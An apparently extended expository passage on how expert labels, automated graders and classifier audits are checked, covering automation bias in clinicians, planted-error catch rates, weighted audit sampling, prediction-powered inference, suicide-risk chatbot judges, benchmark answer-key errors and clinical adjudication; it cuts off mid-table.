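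In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tried to improve on this by having a customised GPT-4 compare its reasoning with the clinician's and point out any differences. Seventy clinicians took part. Those who saw the model's opinion first scored 85%, and those who saw it after giving their own answer scored 82%, up from 75% before they used the model. *AI Consilium* (2026), a review of such trials, reports that clinicians with language models do better on average at several diagnostic tasks, though the size of the benefit varies and publication bias is a substantial concern.

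An expert labeller may find a critique more useful than a suggested verdict, because a critique points to a specific fault that the expert can check. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to write critiques of computer code. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, and evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases involving naturally occurring errors. It also found errors in hundreds of ChatGPT training examples that people had rated "flawless", so labels made without assistance can contain many mistakes too.

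The critics sometimes described bugs that did not exist, which could mislead a reviewer into marking good code as faulty. Teams of contractors and critics caught about as many real bugs as the critics alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. Code suits this method because a reviewer can often run it to check a reported bug. There is no comparable test for a critique that calls a chatbot's reply to a grieving user "too clinical".

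### Physicians who rewrite a model's answers

Model assistance also affects the ideal answers experts write. In an experiment for *HealthBench*, physicians wrote replies to health questions, either alone or with models' replies to work from. Physicians with models' replies improved on those from models available in September 2024, but not on those from GPT-4.1 and o3, the newer OpenAI models tested in April 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians who wrote alone scored lowest.

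This suggests that paying physicians to rewrite a strong model's answers may no longer produce better training data, at least by this benchmark's standards. But the benchmark may have favoured the models. OpenAI notes that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies. Replies also earn points for each desirable item they include, so a physician who cut a long answer down to the essential advice could lose points. GPT-4.1 also graded all the replies, including its own.

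The experiment tested writing rather than judging. A physician who can't improve a fluent answer overall may still notice that it recommends a dangerous dose, so a developer could ask the physician to mark faults in the answer instead of rewriting it.

### Judging before seeing the suggestion

Asking experts to answer before they see the model's suggestion is the most obvious safeguard. Everett and colleagues tested the order by randomly assigning sessions to show the model's opinion before or after the clinician's own answer. Overall scores did not differ significantly, but clinicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. However, the model usually outperformed the clinicians, so following it was usually right. The trial therefore provides little evidence about which order better protects against a wrong suggestion.

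The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all answered before seeing the model's suggestion, but they still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the model was wrong. Answering first therefore doesn't prevent a suggestion from changing the final answer. Its main value for labelling is that it keeps the first answer on record. A developer can test the model against the first answers, and can train it on the revised ones if a separate check shows that the revisions improve accuracy. *WhoSaidIt* also showed model outputs only after annotators had made their first judgments, but it did not measure the effect of this order.

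The model should also work without seeing the expert's answer. In Everett and colleagues' study, the clinicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but judging by the transcripts, the answers seemed to influence it anyway. If so, agreement between the clinician and the model would be weaker evidence that both were right.

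### Hiding the source

Schroeder and colleagues directly tested the effect of hiding that suggestions come from AI. Crowd workers accepted the suggestions at similarly high rates whether or not the form mentioned AI, and rated them about equally helpful. Concealing the source therefore seems to offer little protection against their influence, at least for crowd workers on this task.

Hiding which model wrote a reply, as the *TAF-MED* researchers did, addresses a different problem, which is that experts may favour a product with a good reputation. This is a sensible precaution, but none of these experiments measured how much it changes labels. Researchers could measure the effect with a simple experiment, showing two groups of experts the same replies but revealing the models' names to only one group.

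### Planting known errors

A project manager can mix deliberate mistakes into the suggestions and count how many the reviewers catch. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, did this with 2,784 crowd workers, who checked figures for greenhouse-gas emissions against tables in company reports. Workers caught 82% of planted spelling mistakes, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. In one table, only 21% of workers accepted a correct suggestion that took specialist knowledge to recognise as correct.

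The catch rate allows a manager to estimate how many real errors remain:

estimated real errors = real errors corrected / share of planted errors caught

If reviewers correct 62 real errors about rules and catch 31% of similar planted ones, the suggestions probably contained about 200 such errors, and about 138 remain. If the manager had planted only spelling mistakes, of which reviewers catch 82%, the manager would have estimated a total of about 76 errors, with 14 remaining. Planted errors therefore have to resemble the model's real ones. For a medical chatbot, that means including plausible dosing errors as well as obvious slips.

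The experiment provides less support for the idea that planted errors make reviewers more vigilant. Half the workers began with three wrong suggestions and half with three right ones, and the two groups then performed about equally well. But neither group received feedback on the errors it had missed, so the experiment did not test the version of the method most likely to work.

### Requiring a correction or a reason

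Beck and colleagues also required half the workers to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. In the abstract, they stress that this extra work led people to accept more errors, but these workers also rejected fewer correct suggestions, which offset the harm. The workers who had to enter corrections were 68% accurate, compared with 66% for the others, and a regression showed no clear difference. In safety labelling, though, missing a dangerous reply may be much worse than rejecting a harmless one.

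Requiring a written reason only from reviewers who disagree with the model would probably have a similar effect, because accepting the suggestion would be less work. Requiring a reason either way would be fairer. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports such reasons from radiology residents. Those who changed a grade after seeing an AI's output gave a fairly even mix of reasons, including that the AI had drawn attention to something they had missed and that they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust was the main reason. The study did not compare residents who had to give reasons with those who did not, so requiring reasons remains a recommendation.

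### Warnings, explanations and incentives

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports the clearest improvement from a remedy for automation bias, in a randomised trial with 72 physicians. All had training in AI and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases. The recommendations for three of the cases contained serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, averaged from the judgments of three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval: 1.4 to 13.9).

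The physicians may have improved because the warnings made them think harder, or because they learned from the other models which answers were wrong. The difference hardly matters for patient care, but it matters for a test set, because in the second case the labels would reflect the outputs of four models instead of one.

Explanations have worked less well. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy even when visual explanations accompanied them. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch has suggested showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The mammography experiment tested none of these measures. In Beck and colleagues' study, a bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of workers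 had no meaningful effect. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, but they also rejected more correct suggestions.

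## Audits of classifiers and automated graders against expert labels

A company that screens messages with a classifier needs to know how many violations the classifier misses and how many of its flags are wrong. Because experts can't reread every message, they label a sample without seeing the classifier's decisions, and auditors estimate the error rates from that sample. This simple calculation can give very inaccurate estimates when violations are rare.

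### Sampling flagged and unflagged messages

Suppose a platform handles 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are violations. Its classifier flags 2,000 messages, including 800 of the violations, so its precision is 40% and its recall is 80%. The auditors know only that the classifier flagged 2,000 messages and left 998,000 unflagged.

A random sample of 5,000 from the million messages would contain about five violations, too few for a useful estimate. The auditors therefore sample flagged and unflagged messages separately. If experts label 500 flagged messages, they should find about 200 violations. Each labelled message represents 2,000/500 = 4 flagged messages, so the auditors estimate that the classifier caught 800 violations, with a 95% interval of roughly 725 to 875.

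The experts also label 5,000 unflagged messages. The 200 missed violations are spread over 998,000 messages, so experts who never make a mistake should find about one:

5,000 × 200 / 998,000 ≈ 1

That message stands for 998,000/5,000 = 199.6 unflagged messages, which gives an estimate of about 200 missed violations:

recall = 800 / (800 + 200) = 80%

The weights are essential because an auditor who pooled the labels without them would count 200 caught violations and one missed violation, and report a recall of 99.5%.

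Even with perfect experts and correct weights, the result depends heavily on luck. The table treats the 800 caught violations as known.

| Missed violations in the sample | Probability | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 100% |
| 1 | 37% | 80% |
| 2 | 18% | 67% |
| 3 | 6% | 57% |
| 4 or more | 2% | 50% or less |

If the experts find one missed violation, the 95% interval for the total number missed runs from about 5 to 1,100, so recall could be from 42% to 99%. If they find none, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the share of unflagged messages that are violations at 3/n, where n is the number of messages checked. Here that is 0.06%, or about 600 violations, so recall could still be as low as 57%.

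To estimate the number of missed violations to within 20%, the experts would need to find about 100 of them, which means reading half a million messages. The classifier's scores can reduce this work, because unflagged messages that scored just below the threshold are more likely to be violations. Suppose the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged messages contain 150 of the 200 misses. Labelling 1,000 of those and 4,000 of the rest, rather than 5,000 chosen at random, reduces the standard error of the estimated total from about 200 to about 125. A simple random sample of unflagged messages would need about 13,000 labels for the same precision. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring messages, so the auditors still need to label some of them.

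### When the experts raise false alarms

Now suppose the experts wrongly mark 1% of harmless messages as violations. That is a low error rate for work of this kind, but it overwhelms the audit:

- Harmless messages in the sample: 5,000 − 1 = 4,999
- Harmless messages wrongly marked: 4,999 × 0.01 ≈ 50
- Apparent violations: 50 + 1 = 51
- Estimated missed violations: 51 × 199.6 ≈ 10,180
- Estimated recall: 800 / (800 + 10,180) ≈ 7%

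The classifier misses a fifth of violations, but the auditors conclude that it misses 93%. A larger sample would make them more confident in this figure without correcting it.

Subtracting the expected false alarms doesn't solve the problem, even if the auditors know the 1% rate exactly. The number of apparent violations varies by chance, with a 95% range of about 14 either side of 51. Subtracting 50 leaves an estimate of 1 ± 14, which is compatible with anything from no missed violations to about 3,000.

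The remedy is to have a second expert review every apparent violation, which adds only 51 reviews to the original 5,000. If the second expert also has a 1% false-alarm rate and the errors are independent, about half a false alarm remains on average, and estimated recall rises to 73%. A third review of the cases still labelled as violations would raise it to about 80%.

Again, the two experts' errors may not be independent. If the guideline is ambiguous and the second expert repeats half of the first expert's false alarms, about 26 apparent violations remain and estimated recall is still only 13%. Someone who knows the policy well should therefore decide these cases, with the full context and plenty of time. It also helps to mix in some messages that the first expert passed, because reviewers may judge messages differently if they know that all of them are suspected violations or that most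 are probably false alarms.

Reviewing only the apparent violations does not correct for violations the experts miss. If they overlook 20% of real violations among the unflagged messages, the expected estimate of missed violations falls from 200 to 160 and recall appears to be 83%. This error is much smaller than the one from false alarms, because so few of the messages are violations. Auditors can measure it by planting known violations in the batch.

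### Reviewing only what the classifier flagged

Many companies have experts check flagged messages before acting on them. An audit that uses only those labels can measure the classifier's precision but not its recall, because no one checks the messages it missed. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when patients who test positive are more likely to have the follow-up examination that establishes whether they have the disease.

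Reviewing a few unflagged messages doesn't help measure recall if they aren't representative of the rest. Suppose reviewers check all 2,000 flagged messages and find 800 violations, then check 300 unflagged messages that users reported and find 20 more. The classifier appears to have caught 800 of 820 violations, a recall of 98%.

Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983 for cases where the decision to verify depends only on the test result and other recorded information. It amounts to the weighting used above, which estimates the violation rate among reviewed members of each group and scales it up to the whole group. The correction would fail for the user reports because people report messages based on what is in them, so reported messages don't resemble the rest. Scaling 20 violations in 300 reports up to 998,000 messages would give about 66,500 missed violations and a recall of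 1%.

Methods that send experts the most disputed items create the same problem. Pascual, Bercher and colleagues (2023), in *An Active Learning Pipeline for NLU Error Detection in Conversational Agents*, selected user requests on which a company's classifier and two larger language models disagreed. In a simulation on data from the car industry, labelling these requests, which made up 36% of the training data, produced as good a classifier as labelling all of it. But a company can't use the selected requests to measure how often its classifier is wrong, because they exclude every request that all three models misread in the same way. Pascual and colleagues measured performance on a separate test set instead.

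### Prediction-powered inference

When an automated grader has already judged a large set, auditors can combine its judgments with a small number of expert labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues described a general method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). For an average, such as the share of replies that are unsafe, the estimate is

average model judgment on the large set + average of (expert label − model judgment) on the labelled sample

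The large set gives a precise figure that may be biased, and the labelled sample measures the bias. The sample must be random or have known weights, as in the message audit.

In *RSI-Prime*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) had the language model GLM-5.3 assess 90,738 decisions that AI agents made while training other models, such as which data to use. It classed 7.58% as problematic. Each verdict came from a vote among three assessments, all by GLM-5.3, so voting could not remove a mistake that the model makes every time.

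Suppose experts judge a random 500 of these decisions. They find 20 problems that GLM-5.3 missed and reject 5 that it reported. The average difference is (20 − 5)/500 = 3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 7.58% + 3% ≈ 10.6%. Its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of the differences / 500) ≈ 1.9 percentage points

The large set adds almost nothing to this margin because of its size. The 500 expert labels alone would give a margin of about 2.7 points. Matching the smaller margin without the model's judgments would take nearly twice as many expert labels.

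The method helps only if the differences between the model and the experts vary less than the expert labels themselves. In the example of a million messages, they vary more, because the classifier misses 200 violations and wrongly flags 1,200 messages, a total of 1,400 errors, while only 1,000 messages are violations. With a simple random sample, using the classifier this way would estimate the violation rate less precisely than ignoring it.

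A later version of the method adds a weight, w:

w × average model judgment + average of (expert label − w × model judgment)

With w = 1 this is the original formula, and with w = 0 it uses only the expert labels. The best weight for the messages is about 0.4, which is the classifier's precision, so each flag counts as 0.4 of a violation. At this weight, each expert label is as informative as about 1.5 expert labels used without the classifier. Labelling flagged and unflagged messages separately is still better when violations are this rare.

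The correction makes the grader agree with the experts on average. If both overlook the same kind of dangerous reply, their labels for those replies don't differ, so the correction leaves the estimate too low.

### VERA-MH and replies to suicidal users

VERA-MH, a chatbot test developed at the mental-health company Spring Health, uses one language model to play a distressed user and another to judge the chatbot's replies. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had clinicians check the second model's judgments.

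Six clinicians with 8 to 21 years of experience rated 90 simulated conversations with three chatbots (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3), with three clinicians independently rating each conversation. They assessed whether the chatbot detected the risk, asked about it directly, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and kept to the limits of an AI. They rated each of these five aspects as best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm or not relevant. The automated judges received the same instructions.

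Alpha was 0.77 between individual clinicians and 0.81 between GPT-4o, acting as judge, and the clinicians' majority rating. The higher figure doesn't show that GPT-4o was more reliable than a clinician, because the majority rating of three clinicians varies less than one clinician's rating. The raw counts are a fairer comparison, with two clinicians disagreeing in 229 of 1,350 comparisons and GPT-4o disagreeing with a clinician in 232 of 1,350.

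Those figures cover every kind of rating, but a safety team cares most about the harmful replies. Most of the clinicians rated the potential for harm as high in 106 cases.

| Judge | Alpha with the clinicians' majority | Harmful cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.82 | 82 of 106 (77%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.78 | 90 of 106 (85%) |

Of the four judges tested, Sonnet had the highest alpha but caught the fewest harmful cases, while GPT-5.2 caught the most. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but a developer who chose a judge by overall agreement could easily get one that misses more harmful cases.

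Nearly half of the clinicians' harm ratings were for failing to ask directly about suicidal thoughts or present safety. Only 10 of 322 were for giving information about suicide methods, and because three clinicians rated each conversation, those 10 may come from just a few conversations. The study therefore provides little evidence about how often a judge would catch the most dangerous replies. It does suggest that GPT-4o tends to miss the harm in diagnosing the user. Of the clinicians' ratings on the limits of an AI, 10% were harm ratings for this reason, compared with about 1% of GPT-4o's.

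Agreement also depended on the chatbot. As a judge, GPT-4o had an alpha with the majority of 0.92 on its own conversations and 0.71 on those with Gemini 3. The other judges showed a similar pattern, and the clinicians also agreed with one another most on GPT-4o's conversations, so the gap may be due to its replies being easier to rate rather than to GPT-4o favouring them.

The six clinicians and most of the paper's authors worked for Spring Health, and the clinicians had trained together on the rubric, so outside clinicians might agree less closely with them and with the judge. The clinicians gave the simulated users an average of 2.9 out of 5 for realistic communication. Bentley and colleagues call for external validation of later versions.

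Experts can also audit a chatbot without an automated grader. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) had 43 therapists and trainees play fictional clients and label 829 replies from the open model OLMo-2-32b. Contrary to clinical advice, the model became less likely to invite clients to keep talking as they revealed more risk factors. A checklist about crisis numbers would not have revealed this.

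Only one participant labelled each reply, so the study can't show how often another participant would have disagreed. Judd and colleagues chose this design to cover more replies, and their statistical model allowed for some participants being stricter than others. Testing one model took about 65 hours of clinicians' time. An automated judge can repeat its test on every new version of a model, which is the main reason to spend expert time checking the judge.

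### TASTE and the judgment of research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) audited models on the harder task of choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. There is no answer to look up, so the test measures agreement with experienced researchers.

Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each question's proposals. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. A pair of proposals entered the benchmark only if one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. A cap on how often one proposal could appear left 92 pairs.

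The filtering was necessary because the researchers initially agreed on little. The table shows how often researchers from the other discussion pair shared a preference.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues attribute the rise from 53% to 68% to discussion and confidence together. Across all confidence levels, agreement with outsiders fell slightly after discussion. Discussion may have helped people recognise which of their judgments were sound. The strong-confidence figure after discussion is uncertain because it rests on only 65 comparisons.

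Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers differed. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know of relevant earlier work. More often, they had different expectations about what would work (23%) or weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently (21%). Discussion can't settle whether an untested technique will work, though it can quickly correct a misreading.

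Fable 5, the best model in the August 2026 study, matched the researchers' labels on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. The model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so it is only just distinguishable from guessing. The human figure is an estimate because, for many pairs, no outside researcher had scored both proposals. Baig and colleagues therefore drew a score for each proposal from the researchers available and compared the two. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

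As with the HealthBench grader, the level of agreement between people doesn't limit how well a model can score. A model that always chose the better proposal could score well above 77%.

Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. This and its overall score imply that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question, where guessing would usually do better. The instructions told researchers not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, but models often did so, and removing the question raised their accuracy on these pairs by 17 points. The low score therefore reflects the use of a different criterion as well as weak judgment.

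Readers on the forum LessWrong objected to the comparison of researchers with models in *TASTE*, because only the researchers could discuss their answers. One of the study's authors replied that a fairer conclusion might be that models did worse than pairs of researchers after discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. Both the researchers and the models may have judged better with more time and a chance to search the literature.

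Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance at judging research plans, although both were among the best models on general agentic benchmarks, which test how well a model carries out tasks with many steps. A model can therefore be excellent at such tasks and still be a poor substitute for expert judges of research plans. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses would score between about 40% and 60% in most runs, so small differences between models mean little.

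### Wrong answers in the answer key

Even benchmarks with fixed answers can be disputed, because people wrote the answers. For *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used trained models to find suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets, then asked crowd workers to check them. About half of the suspicious labels were wrong. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the test sets, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, an image collection. These are minimums because nobody checked the labels that the models hadn't flagged.

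Expert-written questions can have high error rates. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from specialists in many fields. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse checked the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions with an AI system that searches scientific papers, and had experts review 150 of them. Published evidence contradicted about 29% of the answers, with a margin of roughly seven percentage points. The exam's organisers later ran their own expert review of biology, chemistry and health questions and reported a lower figure, about 18%. In these fields, the measured error rate depends heavily on how much evidence reviewers need before calling an answer wrong.

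The organisers probably raised the error rate by keeping only questions that leading models failed, because even a perfect model fails a question whose answer key is wrong. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have wrong answers and models solve 80% of the sound ones. Of 100 submissions, 19 sound questions and all 5 faulty ones remain, so 21% of the final set is faulty. Experts reviewing such a set need much more time per question than usual. According to FutureHouse, the exam's reviewers did not have to verify an answer fully if doing so would take more than five minutes.

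Programming benchmarks use automatic tests instead of written answers, and the tests can be faulty too. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a 2024 review in which three software engineers independently checked each of 1,699 tasks, all real problems from software projects. OpenAI kept 500. In 2026, it audited 138 of these 500 tasks, which its model o3 had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. Some tests rejected correct code because it differed from the original programmer's solution, and others checked for features that the task never mentioned.

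Three independent experts had therefore approved at least 82 faulty tasks, about 16% of the benchmark. Reviewers who read a task and its tests may not think of every correct solution, and a model's failed attempt can show them one that the tests reject. OpenAI used such attempts in its next audit, of a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. By then the best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated process that looked for probable faults by examining the models' attempts and the records of their failures.

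Checking a model's failures for benchmark errors becomes more productive as models improve. Suppose 5% of the answers in a benchmark's answer key are wrong. A model that can solve 60% of the questions will fail many sound ones, so only about 12% of its recorded failures will come from the faulty answers. For a model that can solve 98%, the share is over 70%. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) report that when experts regraded models' answers in physics, they found broken evaluations and leading benchmarks that the best models had nearly solved.

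An audit that reviews only failures has its own verification bias. It can find correct answers that the benchmark rejected but not wrong answers that the benchmark accepted, so every correction raises the model's score. A program can pass all the tests and still contain a bug that the tests don't cover. To estimate the true score, auditors also need to review a random sample of passes and weight the passes and failures as in the message audit.

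### When the model may be better than the auditor

*TheoPhysEval* (2026) tests AI agents on unpublished, research-level problems in theoretical physics. Its designers did not filter out problems that models could solve, as the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam did, so they avoided that way of selecting for faulty answer keys. But the grading is automatic and considers only the final answer, so a model's correct answer is marked wrong if an expert made a mistake in the answer key.

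When a model is more accurate than an expert, a disagreement between them is more likely to be the expert's mistake than the model's. Suppose the expert's solutions are right 90% of the time and the model's 98%, with independent errors. The model is right and the expert wrong on 0.98 × 0.10 = 9.8% of problems, and the expert is right and the model wrong on 0.02 × 0.90 = 1.8%. Both are wrong on another 0.2%, usually in different ways. The model is therefore right in about 83% of disagreements. If it were right on only 60% of problems, it would be right in about 13% of disagreements.

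Auditors can't use this calculation to settle a case, because it relies on the model's accuracy, which they are trying to measure. Always deferring to the expert would make a model that is better than the expert look worse than it is, and always deferring to the model would give it a perfect score. Auditors need evidence that doesn't depend on who gave the answer. For example, a physicist can rework the problem by another method, test the answer numerically, or check that it reduces to a known result in a simple case. Finding the faulty step in a solution is often easier than solving the problem, so an expert may be able to judge an answer they could not have produced.

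To limit anchoring, reviewers should receive both solutions in the same format without knowing which came from the model. They should also recheck some problems where the model and the expert agreed, because both may have used the same incorrect formula from a textbook, and comparing their answers would not reveal it.

*LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory, the theory behind particle physics. The best scored above 95%, but models sometimes reached the right answer through reasoning that did not support it. Anyone who plans to reuse a model's derivation, rather than just its final answer, therefore needs experts to check the steps.

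Expert labels on replies to suicidal users or on research proposals can't be checked by repeating a calculation. If a model had better research judgment than the ten researchers behind TASTE, its best judgments would count as errors whenever they contradicted the labels. More discussion among the researchers would not reveal this if they all shared the same mistaken expectation. Someone would have to carry out the research to find out who was right. For example, a laboratory could take 20 pairs of proposals on which the model and the researchers disagreed, run both projects in each pair, and ask other researchers to judge the results without knowing who had preferred which. If the model's choice proved more useful in 15 or more of the 20 pairs, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

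## Clinical review compared with labelling pipelines

Labelling projects have borrowed several procedures that hospitals and clinical trials use to check expert judgments, including double reading and adjudication. These procedures can be less effective for a chatbot's replies, because clinicians who disagree can often order another test or see how the patient fares, while labellers usually have only the text.

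### Four clinical checks and their counterparts

In double reading, two clinicians interpret the same scan or slide, and a third arbitrates if they differ. Lund University describes this as traditional practice in breast screening, where two radiologists read each mammogram. In a labelling pipeline, the equivalent is that two people label the same output independently and a senior expert decides if they disagree.

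Clinical second opinions are not always independent, because the second reader may know the first diagnosis. Researchers at UCLA tested the effect of this knowledge, as Advisory Board (2022) reports. They had 149 pathologists interpret skin biopsies, then gave them the same biopsies more than a year later without telling them they were repeats. The second time, a random subset came with another pathologist's diagnosis. A labelling project could copy this design to separate the influence of an earlier label from an expert's ordinary inconsistency.

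Peer review of past reports happens after the patient's care has moved on. A radiologist who opens an old scan for comparison grades the earlier report, noting any disagreement and whether it mattered. Labelling managers similarly spot-check finished labels. Both checks probably understate disagreement because the reviewer starts from an existing verdict. The radiologist may also know what later happened to the patient, which can make a faint shadow on the old scan look more obvious than it was.

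At a tumour board, surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists meet to agree on a patient's treatment. Each brings evidence that the others may not have examined, such as a scan, a slide or the patient's own account. Labellers in an adjudication meeting have usually all read the same transcript. They can point out a sentence that a colleague overlooked, but they can't supply a kidney test that the transcript leaves out. Dietrich and List's limit on jurors who share the same evidence applies more strictly to these labellers than to a tumour board.

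In clinical trials, doctors at many hospitals report events such as heart attacks, and an endpoint committee decides which reports meet the trial's definition, without knowing who received the treatment. Suppose a drug has no effect and 100 patients in each group have a heart attack. If committee members know who received the drug, and wrongly reject ten heart attacks in that group and none in the other, the drug will appear to prevent 10% of heart attacks. Members who don't know also make mistakes, but they have no reason to make more of them in one group.

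The equivalent precaution in labelling is to hide which model wrote each reply, as *TAF-MED* did. This may work less well than in clinical review, because an expert who has read many replies can sometimes recognise a model by its style.

Trials that measure disease from images often use a central reading centre. In one workflow that Domalpally, Trane and colleagues studied for diabetic eye disease, two readers grade each photograph independently and a senior reader resolves any disagreement. Some review committees also have rules for cases where the evidence is inconclusive. Shrestha, a physician whose consultancy prepares applications to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), cites a committee for a sepsis device that could class a case as indeterminate. Labellers who must choose between "safe" and "unsafe" can't do this, so their data don't distinguish unanswerable cases from clear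 ones.

### How often pathologists agree

In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) measured agreement among pathologists, whose diagnoses are often treated as definitive. They divided 240 biopsies into four sets of 60 and had 115 US pathologists diagnose one set each. To set the reference standard, three leading breast pathologists diagnosed every case separately, then settled their differences in discussion, including four day-long meetings.

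Two of the categories lie between harmless tissue and invasive cancer. Atypia means abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) is a growth of cancerous cells that remain inside the milk ducts.

| Panel's final diagnosis | Share of test cases | Agreement: participants | Agreement: panel members' first diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 30% | 87% | 91% |
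| Atypia | 30% | 48% | 80% |
| DCIS | 30% | 84% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 10% | 96% | 97% |
| All cases | 100% | 75.3% | 90.3% |

The panel members' figures are inflated because their own diagnoses helped to set the standard. At first, all three agreed on only 75% of cases. Elmore and colleagues write that there is no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict patients' outcomes better than the participants'. The 48% for atypia is therefore a comparison of ordinary pathologists with three respected ones, and it can't be read as an error rate.

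The test was also harder than practice. Participants saw one slide per case, with no extra stains or common definitions, and couldn't consult anyone. Davidson points out in *“Take two”?* that most pathologists share difficult cases with colleagues. Atypia made up 30% of the test cases but accounts for only 4–10% of ordinary breast biopsies. According to The ASCO Post, the estimated rate of disagreement fell to about 8% when the researchers adjusted for the mix of diagnoses in US women aged 50 to 59. Agreement on the benign diagnoses that most women receive would be 97.1%.

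A test of model outputs that is full of borderline replies will likewise understate how often experts would agree on ordinary traffic.

### What a second opinion can fix

Elmore (2016) used the same diagnoses to simulate 12 ways of obtaining second opinions. Giving every case a second opinion reduced the misclassification rate from 24.7% to 18%, according to Cutler and Kolter.

The formula for three independent voters predicts a larger gain than the simulation if every reading is assumed to have the same 75.3% chance of matching the panel. With a third reader settling disagreements, misclassification would then fall to about 15%. Applying the formula to each category separately gives about 19%, much closer to the simulation, because the chance differs greatly between categories. Extra readers remove most of the errors on benign tissue and DCIS but do nothing for atypia, where a single reader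 agrees with the panel slightly less than half the time.

Participants could also say when they would want a second opinion, and did so for 36% of their readings. They matched the panel on 63% of those readings, compared with 82% of the rest, so they had some sense of when they might be wrong. However, these figures imply that about 800 of the roughly 1,700 disagreements with the panel came from readings for which the pathologist didn't want a second opinion. If expert labellers judge their own uncertainty about as well, an "unsure" button would catch only around half of the labels that a panel would change, and a random check of the confident labels would still be necessary.

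The panel's judgments have since served as labels for AI. *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures for Automated Differentiation* used consensus diagnoses that three experts had made of 240 digitised breast biopsies in the same line of research. Scoring a classifier against these diagnoses can't show whether another panel would set the boundaries of atypia differently.

### What discussion adds to a vote

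Duggan, Reicher and Shetty (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, had six radiologists review 1,100 chest X-rays for six findings. The radiologists first worked alone. They then formed two panels of three, which made it possible to check whether a second panel would reach the same label. Each panel discussed its disagreements in writing through a website.

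Taking the majority vote of each panel improved agreement for all six findings: airspace opacity (a hazy area in the lung), an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs, fractures, nodules and collapsed lung. Discussion improved it further for an enlarged heart, fractures and collapsed lung, largely by reducing misses. Two rounds of discussion resolved most disagreements.

The pattern makes sense if discussion helps most when one reader can show another something specific. A radiologist can point to a fracture line that a colleague overlooked, and readers can measure a heart. If readers disagree about how hazy an area must be to count as an opacity, discussion may only reveal that they use different thresholds. Duggan and colleagues recommend choosing the method to suit the finding. For some findings, that could mean counting a case as positive if any reader reports it.

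The result is another reason for labelling projects to have experts discuss questions with a checkable answer, such as those about doses. But even when two panels agree on a label, it may still be wrong, since both would miss a tumour that only a CT scan could reveal.

Meetings are hard to arrange because several specialists have to be free at the same time. *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ali, Basham and colleagues, 2019) tested whether panels could work remotely instead. Five panels of three retina specialists graded the same 499 images. One panel met in person, much as in Krause and colleagues' study. In the other four, the specialists reviewed disputed images in turn, online and at different times, until they agreed. Two of these four panels also used a checklist of the features behind each grade.

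| Panels | Weighted kappa with the in-person panel |
|---|---|
| Remote, grade only | 0.948 and 0.943 |
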